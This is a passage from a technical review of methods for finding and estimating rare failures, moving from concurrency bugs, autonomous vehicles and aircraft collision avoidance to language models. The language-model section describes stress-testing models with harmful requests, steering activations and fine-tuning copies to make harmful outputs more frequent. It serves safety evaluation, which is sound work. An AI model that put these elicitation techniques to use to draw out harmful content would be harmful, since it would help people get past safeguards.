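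Guided search can also make a failure easier to reproduce after testers have found it. In *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* (2025), Weiss, Amram and colleagues studied 17 concurrency bugs, which occur when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. For example, two threads may both read a counter at 0, add one, and write back 1, so one of the additions is lost. This happens only if the threads take their steps in a particular order.

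The researchers simulated each buggy program with adjustable delays between the steps and some random noise, so each setting θ of the delays has a failure chance, q(θ). They looked for the setting with the highest failure chance using random search, a genetic algorithm with a population of 50, simulated annealing, and a learned model that combined several standard classifiers. The model predicted which settings were most likely to fail, and each round of testing mixed its top choices with random ones. The researchers ran each method 50 times on each bug, then reran the best setting from each search many more times to measure its true failure chance.

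The learned model clearly outperformed the genetic algorithm and random search. With a bug called Racy Increment, it needed fewer than 1,100 tests to find settings that failed more than 90% of the time. After 3,900 tests, the genetic algorithm had reached a failure rate of about 7% and random search about 3%. A developer trying to watch the bug happen would need about one run on average with the learned model's settings, 14 with the genetic algorithm's, and 33 with random search's.

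The comparison wasn't quite even, because Weiss and colleagues gave the model some settings that had already triggered the bug as its first training examples, and they don't describe doing anything similar for the other methods. Random search also ran each setting 30 times to estimate its chance of failure, so 3,900 runs would cover only 130 settings.

The reported results conflict, so it is hard to say how the genetic algorithm compares with random search. One set of averages after 3,900 tests is 0.87 for the learned model, 0.46 for the genetic algorithm, 0.39 for random search and 0.11 for simulated annealing. Another set, apparently from the same experiment, is 0.60, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.04. Both sets rank the methods in the same order, with the genetic algorithm slightly ahead of random search. In the table of results, the genetic algorithm is significantly better than random search on 12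 of the 17 bugs, but according to the text, it didn't significantly outperform any method on any bug.

Each search looked for one known bug and succeeded if it made that bug frequent. The researchers did not count failing runs in a normal test or types of failure. They tuned the programs so that failures would be unlikely under the default settings, but they grouped the bugs by the highest failure chance that any method achieved. A bug in the "low" group may therefore have been fairly common under random sampling, and one in the "high" group may have been extremely rare until a search found the right delays.

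### A case where random search won

Guided search can also do worse than random sampling because of where it starts. *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues, 2025) looked for small changes to a planned route that would make a vessel sail erratically. It simulated a tanker and two underwater vehicles, and used the genetic algorithm NSGA-II with two scores, one rewarding routes close to the original and the other rewarding long, wandering paths.

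The researchers tried three ways of choosing the initial population of ten. The first used only slight changes to the original route, the second mixed these with random routes, and the third used random routes plus the original. Each version had 10,000 simulations per search, as did random search, and they repeated every search 30 times.

This produced nine comparisons between a guided search and random search. Guided search did better in five, random search did better in one, and three showed no significant difference. Those three were all on the same underwater vehicle. Random search did better on the other vehicle, Remus100, when the guided search began with slight changes to the original route. The two versions of guided search with random routes in the initial population outperformed random search on Remus100, so the narrow starting population probably caused the poor result.

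The researchers judged all the searches by hypervolume, which measures the quality of the set of trade-offs a search found between the two scores. Hypervolume doesn't count failing runs or types of failure. To study variety, they separately classified each path by which of its legs were stable, which were unstable and which the vessel failed to complete.

On the vehicle with the three ties, the search that started near the original route found 36% of the possible path types on average, while the one that started with random routes found 75%. Their hypervolumes weren't significantly different, so a tester who looked only at this main measure would have thought the two searches equally good.

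Nylænder and colleagues didn't report how often random routes made the vessels sail erratically. In the guided searches' final results, more than 80% of the tanker's legs were unstable, compared with 18% to 25% for the underwater vehicles. This suggests the tanker was easy to destabilize, but the searches selected these results, so they can't be used to determine the base rate.

### How much of this evidence concerns rare failures?

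The measures differ so much that the results can't be averaged:

| Study | What it measures | Frequency under random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Clegg and Alexander | Risk score | 1 in 100,000 for scores above 1,000 |
| Li and colleagues | Violations and violation types | Roughly 1 in 330, from a single failure |
| Chen and colleagues | Collisions and collision types | Unknown |
| Zhou | Crashing scenarios of one general type | 1 in 23 |
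| Weiss and colleagues | Failure chance of the best setting for a known bug | Low by design, but not given for each bug |
| Nylænder and colleagues | Trade-off between two scores | Unknown |

Guided search usually raises the failure rate or the score, and this finding is fairly convincing because it holds across different simulators, systems and algorithms. There is less evidence on failure types, and the results depend heavily on the design of the search, as the gap between AV-Fuzzer and the conflict method shows.

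In the table, the gains from guided search are larger for rarer failures, but part of this trend is automatic. The genetic algorithm tripled the failure rate in Zhou's tests, where D was 23. AV-Fuzzer produced 13 times as many violations as random search, where D was about 330, and the air-traffic search saved a factor of about 67 on scores with a D of around 100,000 or more. A rarer failure leaves room for a larger gain. If one random test in 23 fails, no method can raise the failure rate more than 23-fold, because every test would then be failing.

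The air-traffic experiment also suggests that a guided search's advantage over random sampling depends on more than how rare high scores are. High scores were equally rare whether mutations moved an entry time by up to 300 seconds or by up to 30, but only the search with small mutations clearly beat its random baseline. Each small change preserved most of the risk the search had already reached, so it could progress through many intermediate levels.

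None of the experiments in the table reports how often a search found each failure type alongside how often that type occurred under random sampling. Uesato and colleagues came closest with their humanoid and driving agents, since they measured both the random baseline and the effort guided search took for each agent. But each agent had only one broad kind of failure, a fall for the humanoid and a crash for the driving agent.

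Collecting such evidence takes a lot of simulation time. Suppose a failure type has a D of 10,000 and each search has 5,000 runs. Random search would find the failure in 39% of searches. If a genetic algorithm's true success rate were 70%, testers would need about 37 searches with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The genetic searches alone would take 185,000 runs, or about 460 days of simulation at AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes per run.

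The testers would also have to measure D. Estimating it to within a factor of two takes about 12 failures, or 120,000 random runs, which would add 300 days. They could avoid these runs by deliberately adding a fault to the software and choosing how often its trigger occurs. On a simulator as fast as the one Clegg and Alexander used, which ran a million scenarios in 165 hours, the genetic searches would take about 31 hours.

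## Which methods are designed to reach rare failures?

A genetic algorithm's log doesn't record how likely each failure is. Importance sampling and subset simulation keep track of this, so they can find rare failures and also estimate the failure probability p. Testers can also do both with a predictor trained on a system's earlier failures. Adaptive stress testing, diffusion-guided search and chip designers' coverage-directed methods find failures but don't estimate p. Each method needs something that random search doesn't, such as a graded score or control over the simulator's random numbers.

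### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous settings more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for it. The tester chooses a second distribution, called the proposal, and draws settings from that. If a setting θ has probability P(θ) under the sampling distribution and Q(θ) under the proposal, its weight is

w(θ) = P(θ) / Q(θ)

and the estimate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) × [w(θ₁)c₁ + w(θ₂)c₂ + … + w(θₙ)cₙ]

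where c is 1 for a failing run and 0 for a passing one. If the proposal draws a setting 50 times too often, each of its failures counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

The fast left-side crossings occur in one run in 100 and fail one time in 50, so p is one in 5,000. If the proposal puts such a crossing in half of all runs, each crossing has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A test of 1,000 runs will produce about 500 crossings and 10 failures, which gives an estimate of 10 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Random search would need about 50,000 runs to produce ten failures.

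The method underestimates p if the proposal misses a failure region. Suppose the system also has an overtaking failure with probability 0.0001, which brings the total p to 0.0003. A proposal that draws only crossings can never produce the overtaking failure, so its estimate will converge to 0.0002. More runs will narrow the confidence interval around that wrong value.

The half-and-half proposal can produce the overtaking failure, but about 95% of 1,000-run tests won't contain one, and their estimates will again be around 0.0002. In the other 5%, a single overtaking failure with a weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.0022, seven times the true value. The average over many tests is correct, but a team that runs only one test will probably get an estimate that is too low, and nothing in the log will show the error.

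In a deterministic simulator, the best proposal would draw only failing settings, in their natural proportions. Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly p, so one run would be enough to find p. Building this proposal requires already knowing p and all the failures, so testers have to approximate it.

### Making traffic dangerous at the right moments

A highway drive contains thousands of random choices by other drivers. If a proposal changes all of them, the weights multiply across every choice, and the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with their number. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this by changing very few choices, reasoning that most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time.

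They first built ordinary traffic from recordings of real drivers in Michigan. Once per simulated second, each vehicle picks one of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations) with the frequency that real drivers showed in that situation. The adversarial version adds three steps:

1. For every manoeuvre open to a nearby vehicle, the program multiplies its natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The product is the manoeuvre's "criticality".
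2. The program picks the vehicle with the highest total criticality. With probability ε, this vehicle chooses its manoeuvre as in ordinary traffic, and otherwise it chooses in proportion to criticality.
3. All other vehicles drive normally. The program records the weight P/Q of the selected vehicle's manoeuvre and multiplies these weights over the run.

The crash estimates come from simple stand-in models of the car, because testers usually can't see inside the real driving software. The stand-ins can be wrong, and ε limits the effect of their errors. With ε at 0.5, a manoeuvre that the stand-in wrongly rates as harmless still occurs at least half as often as in ordinary traffic, and the weight at any one moment can't exceed 2. The search can therefore still find a type of crash that the stand-in misses, though this may be a little harder than with random search.

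Feng and colleagues tested one car that followed standard driver models and another that had learned to drive by trial and error. They ran 400-metre tests until the estimated crash rate reached a set precision of about 30%.

| | Standard driver model | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
| Tests needed in ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed in adversarial traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
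| Reduction | about 500-fold | about 6,000-fold |

The program changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around each car. After weighting, the learned driver's rates for all five crash types matched those in ordinary traffic to within the set precision.

In adversarial traffic, the learned driver crashed in 4.6% of tests, compared with about one test in six million in ordinary traffic. The crash rate rose nearly 300,000-fold, but the number of tests needed fell by a much smaller factor, probably because many of the extra crashes are so unlikely on a real road that their weights are close to zero. A raw count of failures would exaggerate the method's benefit.

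The 6,000-fold figure is rough. When Feng and colleagues repeated the adversarial test ten times at each of three values of ε, the learned driver needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, well below 23,200. The true saving may be larger, but the wide spread also suggests that a few heavily weighted crashes determine when the test stops. The experiment also left out bad weather and other problems for the car's sensors, so the crash rates cover only dangers from other drivers.

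### Subset simulation

Subset simulation needs no guess about where the failures are. It uses a graded score to approach them through a series of easier targets. If F is the failure, and F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly strict versions of "close to failure", then

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_L)

Each factor after the first is the chance of meeting one target given that the run has met the previous one. Nine factors of 0.1 and a last one of 0.2 multiply to two in ten billion, although no single factor is hard to measure.

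Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the procedure:

1. Draw n random settings, run them and rank them by score.
2. Set the first target so that the best 10% meet it. This makes the first factor 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to each surviving setting. If a change makes a value less likely under the sampling distribution, accept it only some of the time, in proportion to the loss in likelihood. Run the new setting and keep it if it still meets the target. Otherwise, count the old one again.
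4. Continue until there are n settings again, then set the next target at their best 10%.
5. Stop when at least 10% of the settings are real failures. This share is the last factor.

A genetic algorithm also keeps the best settings and alters them, but it lacks the acceptance rule in the third step. That rule keeps the surviving settings in their natural proportions, so the share that meets the next target estimates a real probability.

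Zuev's main example has 1,000 independent inputs, each following a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if their sum exceeds 200. The exact value of p is 1.27 in 10 billion, so random search would need about 7.9 billion runs on average to see one failure. Subset simulation used 3,000 settings per level. In one simulation, the first six levels contained no failures, and the next four contained 3, 6, 59 and 582. The estimate was

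0.1⁹ × 582/3,000 ≈ 1.9 in 10 billion

from about 27,000 evaluations of the system.

Zuev repeated the procedure 100 times. The estimates averaged 1.18 in 10 billion, close to the true value, but their standard deviation was 74% of the mean. A single estimate can therefore place the failure on the logarithmic scale of difficulty, but it can't show that a repair has halved the failure's probability. Random sampling would need about 14 billion runs to match the accuracy of a single estimate. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the mean would require averaging about 55 repetitions, or 1.5 million evaluations in total.

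The size of the changes in the third step matters, as it did in the air-traffic search by Clegg and Alexander. If the changes are large, most new settings miss the target and the procedure counts the same settings repeatedly, while small changes produce near-copies of the existing settings. Zuev recommends a size at which 30% to 50% of the new settings meet the target.

### When the levels lead to the wrong place

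The product formula is exact for any score, but the sampling can still fail. In Zuev's example, every increase in the sum brings the system closer to failure. With the black swan function, the score can instead improve steadily on the wrong side of a boundary.

Suppose a system has two failure regions. The first has a probability of one in ten million, and the score changes gradually as settings get closer to it. The second has a probability of one in 100,000, but the settings around it have ordinary scores. About 97% of the time, none of the first 3,000 random settings will land in the second region. The procedure then discards the settings near that region because they miss the first target, and small changes to the remaining settings are unlikely to reach it. The procedure will estimate the failure probability at about one in ten million, which is a hundred times too low.

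Repeating the procedure might not expose the error, since most repetitions would give similar estimates. In the other 3%, one of the first settings would fall in the second region and meet every later target, producing an estimate of around one in 3,000, about 30 times too high. A tester who saw 97 similar results and three much higher ones might discard the three, even though they would be the only evidence of the main failure. It would be wiser to examine the extreme results first.

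A pass-or-fail score causes a more basic problem, because if all 3,000 settings pass, they tie and there is no best 10%. Uesato and colleagues gave this as their reason for not trying subset simulation on their humanoid and driving agents. They didn't test this, but it agrees with Vořechovský's finding that several guided methods failed completely on pass-or-fail results.

### Searching for the most likely path to failure

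Adaptive stress testing treats the environment as an opponent that chooses a disturbance at every time step. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) to test prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for large passenger and cargo aircraft. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, which followed a statistical model built from radar records of US air traffic.

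The search tries to maximize a total reward. At each step, the reward is the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance. At the end, the search receives a large bonus if the aircraft came too close, or a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so once the search has found a failure, it favours the most probable failing path.

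For example, a sequence of ten disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each has a combined probability of about one in 1,000. A sequence of nine disturbances with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.0001 has a combined probability of about one in 26,000. If both sequences end in a near-collision, the search will rank the first higher, even though nine of the ten disturbances in the second are ordinary.

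To choose the disturbances, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search stores the paths it has tried as a branching tree. At each branch, it either tries something new or returns to the earlier choice with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(ln N / m)

where N is the number of visits to that branch, m is the number of times it has made that choice, and c sets how adventurous the search is. The second term grows for neglected choices, which reduces the risk of settling too early on one kind of encounter. When the search reaches the end of the stored tree, it finishes the run at random and updates the averages along the path.

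The prototype came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search couldn't save a promising moment and return to it. The search instead chose a random seed at each step, rather than the disturbance itself, and could recreate a moment by replaying the same seeds from the start. This makes the method usable with many closed simulators, but it wouldn't work reliably where the same seed can give different results, as in many of the CARLA scenarios.

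Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of those positions. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random search found none. In one of the 18 cases, the system told the first aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second response delay. The first aircraft then began climbing from below the other, and the order to reverse came too late.

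With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and were told to fly at the same vertical rate, so they closed in on each other without separating vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

These results can't be used to estimate p. The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search succeeded, and those positions were already likely to lead to a conflict. From the other 82, there may have been no reachable failure, or the search may have missed one. After finding one failure, the search spends its remaining effort making that path more probable, so most of the variety has to come from many starting positions.

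Which failure is most likely also depends on how the pilots are modelled. In some of the failures, an aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues considered this even rarer in reality than in their model, which ignored the traffic warnings that pilots receive beforehand.

A variant of the method compares two systems by giving both simulators the same seeds and rewarding a failure in only one of them. Over 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that the older system, TCAS, avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. These counts can't measure how much safer ACAS X is, but a developer would need to know about the 28 cases before replacing TCAS. The same search could look for failures that a repair has introduced.

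### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues showed in 2018 how to guide a search using only pass-or-fail results. Their humanoid fell only once in 110,000 runs, which gave them far too few falls to learn from. But earlier versions from partway through training had fallen much more often, and the training log already contained those falls.

They trained a neural network on this log to predict the chance of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To find a failure in the final agent, the search draws many random starting positions, rates them with the network and simulates only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. It repeats this until the agent fails. Rating a position takes almost no time compared with simulating it. This search found a fall by the humanoid in a median of 33 runs.

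The search uses only the order in which the network ranks positions by danger, so it would stay the same if the network rated every position ten times too dangerous. The method also needs the final agent to fail in ways related to its predecessors' failures, because a new kind of failure that appears only late in training would be absent from the early logs.

The same network can guide importance sampling. If the tester can choose the starting position but not the chance events during the run, the proposal with the lowest variance draws positions in proportion to

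P(θ) × √q(θ)

where q(θ) is the chance that a run from θ fails. Relative to its natural frequency, a position that fails 1% of the time should appear a tenth as often as one that always fails. A pure search would ignore it completely. In practice, the program draws a random position, keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of the network's prediction, and otherwise discards it without running it. The weights then correct for the discarded positions.

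This reduced the number of runs much less than the search for a single failure did. For the humanoid, a 95% chance of estimating p within a factor of three required 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random sampling. That is a 34-fold reduction, while the reduction for finding one fall was about 3,100-fold. For the car, the reductions were about 15-fold for the estimate and about 200-fold for finding one failure. The reduction is smaller for an estimate because it has to account for all failures, including those from positions that the network rates as fairly safe.

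If the network underestimates the risk of a group of dangerous positions, the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random sampling alongside the guided method and using the random result if it contains at least several failures. This at most doubles the computation. The precaution is sensible with any of these methods, but it only catches failures common enough for random search to find.

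### Diffusion-guided search

DiffTilt, a method from Khandait and colleagues, steers both the inputs and the course of the run, because failures that need two rare things to coincide are hard to reach by steering only one. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. Each example here is an input to the system paired with the behaviour that followed.

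The search then "tilts" the model towards failure. If S is a score that is higher for more dangerous examples, the new probability of each example is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(βS)

where β sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose failures have a probability of one in 10,000 and every failure scores exactly 1 point higher than every pass. With β at 5, the tilt multiplies the odds of failure by e⁵, or 148, and about 1.5% of examples fail. With β at 10, about 69% do. If passes and failures score the same, the tilt changes nothing, and if passes score higher, it makes failures rarer still. Khandait and colleagues prove that tilting helps exactly when the average of e^(βS) is higher among failures than among passes.

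A search begins by drawing and scoring a small batch of examples, and a second network learns to predict the scores. The diffusion model then generates candidates, using the second network to steer each noise-removing step towards higher predicted scores. The program runs one promising candidate in the real simulator, adds the result to its data, retrains the second network and repeats. A candidate counts as a failure only if it fails in the real simulator, so an error in the diffusion model can waste a run but can't create a false failure.

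Khandait and colleagues compared DiffTilt with FReaK, an established method that builds a simplified model of the system and optimizes against it. On an automatic transmission, FReaK found violations of all ten safety rules in every search, while DiffTilt never found violations of three of them. Two of those three rules require the transmission to stay in a gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Many different throttle and brake inputs get the same score on such a rule, so the score doesn't indicate how to change the inputs to get closer to a violation.

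DiffTilt did better on some of the more complicated rules for a line of five cars. These are the results of ten searches with each method, using a first batch of 16 for DiffTilt:

| Rule | FReaK: successes | FReaK: average runs | DiffTilt: successes | DiffTilt: average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC4 | 10 | 177 | 3 | 25 |
| CC5 | 10 | 48 | 9 | 20 |
| CCx | 10 | 111 | 10 | 18 |

The averages include only successful searches, and DiffTilt had to stop after 46 runs. Its average on CC4 would therefore be low even if most failures took hundreds of runs to find. CCx is the fairest comparison because both methods always succeeded, and DiffTilt needed about a sixth as many runs there. DiffTilt also succeeded in every search on all six versions of the tractor-trailer task. FReaK succeeded only sometimes on four of them, but it couldn't use the detailed score that guided DiffTilt.

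The table doesn't count the 4,000 example runs used to train the diffusion model. With only 500, the model did clearly worse. A team can reuse the trained model for many rules on the same system without repeating those runs. For a single rule, though, 4,000 random runs would probably be enough to show a failure with a difficulty of 4,000. Training the model makes most sense for failures much rarer than that, or for many rules. DiffTilt also gives no estimate of p in these experiments, even though its mathematics comes from importance sampling.

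### Easier neighbours in chip verification

Chip designers face a similar problem when they test a processor in simulation. They list thousands of events the tests should trigger, such as a memory buffer filling just as an interrupt arrives, and count how often random test programs trigger each one. The counts give a difficulty degree for every event that has occurred. Coverage-directed generation uses the counts to adjust the random generator so that it targets events that rarely or never occur.

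An event with a count of zero provides no direction for the search, so engineers use related events in its place. Suppose a buffer has 16 slots and 100,000 simulations have never filled it:

| Slots in use | Simulations | Difficulty degree |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 13 | 250 | 400 |
| 14 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 15 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 16 | 0 | no value |

The search can first adjust the generator, for example by raising the share of memory instructions, until 14 slots fill regularly, then aim for 15 and finally 16. This resembles subset simulation, but engineers choose the intermediate events from the chip's design and don't need a numerical score for each run. After each adjustment, the counts come from the adjusted generator, so they no longer estimate how often the event would occur in the original test.

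A poor choice of neighbours can mislead the search, just as a bad score can. For example, heavy memory traffic might be enough to fill 14 slots, while filling all 16 might also require another part of the chip to stall. Adding memory instructions would then make 14 full slots common without making 16 any more likely.

### What each method needs

| Method | Graded score | Known sampling distribution | Earlier failures | Control over the simulator | Result |
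|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Not required | Yes | Helpful for choosing the proposal | Choice of settings | Failures and p |
| Subset simulation | Yes | Yes | No | Choice of all random inputs | Failures and p |
| Adaptive stress testing | Very helpful | Yes, to rank the paths | No | Seed or disturbance at each step | Likely failures |
| Learned failure predictor | No | Yes, to estimate p | Yes, from weaker versions | Choice of starting conditions | Failures and p |
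| DiffTilt | Yes | No, but it needs example runs | No | Choice of inputs | Failures |
| Coverage-directed generation | No, but it needs related events | No | No | Choice of generator settings | Rare events |

For these methods, controlling the simulator's random numbers matters more than reading its internal state, which none of them needs to do. In subset simulation, for instance, if the tester doesn't control all the randomness, a setting that meets a target in one run may miss it in the next, so the levels no longer define exact sets of settings.

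The aircraft test has a good distance score and controllable sensor errors, so subset simulation would be a reasonable first choice for estimating p, and adaptive stress testing for finding failures to repair. For a rule such as "the software must not freeze", a log of freezes from earlier versions would probably be more useful than any score an engineer could invent. Without such a log, a graded score or a related event to aim for, the tester has to rely on random search or an expert's guess about where to look.

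## How are rare failures of language models estimated?

Testers can treat a language model much like the aircraft simulator. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far. A run is one sampled response to one prompt. The prompt is the setting θ, and the sampling distribution is the mix of prompts the test draws from. A judge, often another language model, decides whether the response is a failure. The failure probability p is again the average of q(θ), the chance that a response to prompt θ fails.

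A language model calculates the probability of every token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the exact probability of the whole response. Importance sampling requires this probability to compute its weights, but many simulators can't provide it.

### From a test to a billion queries

Suppose a behaviour has a difficulty degree D of 10 million. A test of 100,000 queries will produce 0.01 failures on average, so it has a 99% chance of missing the behaviour. A billion queries from the same distribution will produce about 100 failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, the behaviour would appear about 250 times a day.

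A model can pass a test with no failures and still fail many times in wider use. If 100,000 responses contain no failures, the rule of three puts the difficulty D (the inverse of the failure rate) above about 33,000 with 95% confidence. That bound still allows up to about 30,000 failures in a billion queries.

Many tests sample only one response per query, so they can miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, they first had each model write one response by always choosing the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 responses.

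| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. The result for Olmo suggests a lower error rate, at most about one in 50,000 if the rate is the same for every request. But the judge may make more mistakes on the other models' responses.

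### Rare prompts

A failure can be rare because few prompts trigger it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early step toward measuring such failures, estimates how often a chosen token would be the model's most probable next token when prompts are drawn at random. For the rarest tokens, ordinary sampling almost always gives a count of zero.

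*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the weaknesses of the methods Wu and Hilton tried. Importance sampling over prompts often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. A second method splits each of n activations (the numbers the network computes internally) into two parts and recombines the parts into n² artificial activations. It treats the two parts as independent, although they are not quite, and it tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

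Parulekar and Liu instead applied a method related to subset simulation to the activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method did better than the recombination method on two of three small models and about as well on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate, so a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it.

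### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to forecast the worst queries in a much larger deployment. The method has four steps:

1. Measure q, the chance of the behaviour, for each test query. Testers can sample many responses and count. If the behaviour is one exact piece of text, they can calculate q from the token probabilities without sampling.
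2. Convert each q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts such a line for many distributions. The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the worst query's log₁₀ difficulty by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a q of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a q of one in 10,000. The log difficulty has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues from there:

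| Number of queries | Log₁₀ difficulty of the worst query | Chance of the behaviour per response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

The same line helps to forecast the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behaviour:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

The probability of at least one failure can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. Across 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is 63%.

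In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error was calculated over the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

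These figures are for the probability of one specific text. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts depend on ten queries, so another test set can give noticeably different forecasts. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking it would take up to billions of queries.

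### Rare responses to one prompt

Sampling 100 responses can't measure a q of one in a million, so several groups have developed methods for estimating q for a single prompt. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing responses from an altered copy of the model. They made harmful responses more common by adding the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples to the copy's activations as it wrote. With 500 to 1,000 responses, the weighted estimates generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Some of those direct estimates are weak evidence, because a single harmful response in 10,000 gives the same exact interval for 1/q as the overtaking failure, from 1,800 to 395,000.

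In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) chose TinyStories-8M, a model small enough to sample millions of times. The model writes children's stories, so they treated hard-to-read text as the unwanted behaviour and measured it with a standard readability formula. Their method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours hard-to-read text. They used several strengths of this bias, then combined the samples and reweighted them to recover the model's original probabilities.

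Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, this method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did. The errors are still large for the lowest probabilities. Doubling the number of steps changed some of these estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues consider them likely to be right only to the order of magnitude. Many of the sampled texts that were hardest to read repeated a fragment such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave some of this gibberish a high probability.

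In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They then sampled from the copy and applied importance weights. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen token in a short text, which is harmless but let them check their estimates against precise reference values. At every step the model gives the probability that the chosen token comes next, so even a text without the token helps to measure how rare it is.

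For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, each estimate used 128 samples. Typically, 95% of the estimates for an event were within a factor of 15 of the reference value. For 50-token texts with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, whereas direct sampling would have needed 92 million. Including the training of the copy, the method was about 950 times more efficient than direct sampling.

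The saving was much smaller when three chosen tokens all had to appear, in any order. For the rarest such combination, with a probability of about one in 270,000, the saving was 11-fold, including training. For the more common combinations, training took more computation than it saved. Serious failures are probably more like these combinations than like single tokens, because they can happen in many different ways. Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman and colleagues' sampler on the single-token events, and it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000.

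Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble, estimates how often a model fails without using an altered copy of the model. The model writes many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals so that the partial responses can be grouped by how likely they seem to end in failure. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, which share the group's weight equally. For example, if a group that seems likely to fail has 1% of the total weight and gets 200 continuations, each carries 0.005%. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the responses that fail. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however the groups are formed, but poor grouping makes individual estimates less accurate.

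### An estimate for jailbreaks

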